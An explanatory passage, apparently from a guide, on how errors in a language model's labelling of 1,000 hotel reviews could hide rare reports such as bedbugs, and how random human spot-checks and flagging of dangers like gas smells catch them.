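The procedure works despite the 13 labelling errors because enough correct labels remain. It would fail if all 30 guests had described bites without naming the insects and the model had labelled all their reviews "poor sleep". The count for bedbugs would then be zero, so the sample would reserve no places for them. The final check would miss the omission because it compares the summary with the labels, not with the reviews. The same could happen if the list of labels had no entry for pests.

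Someone therefore has to check the first step against the original text. A person who reads 100 of the 1,000 reviews at random has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one of the 30 reports, and could then correct the labels. If only one guest had reported a problem, the chance would be 10%.

Some dangers, such as a smell of gas, matter even when only one guest reports them. For these, it is better to have the model flag any review that might qualify and have a person read every flagged review. With a false alarm rate of 5%, that would mean reading about 50 reviews, which would take about 20 minutes.
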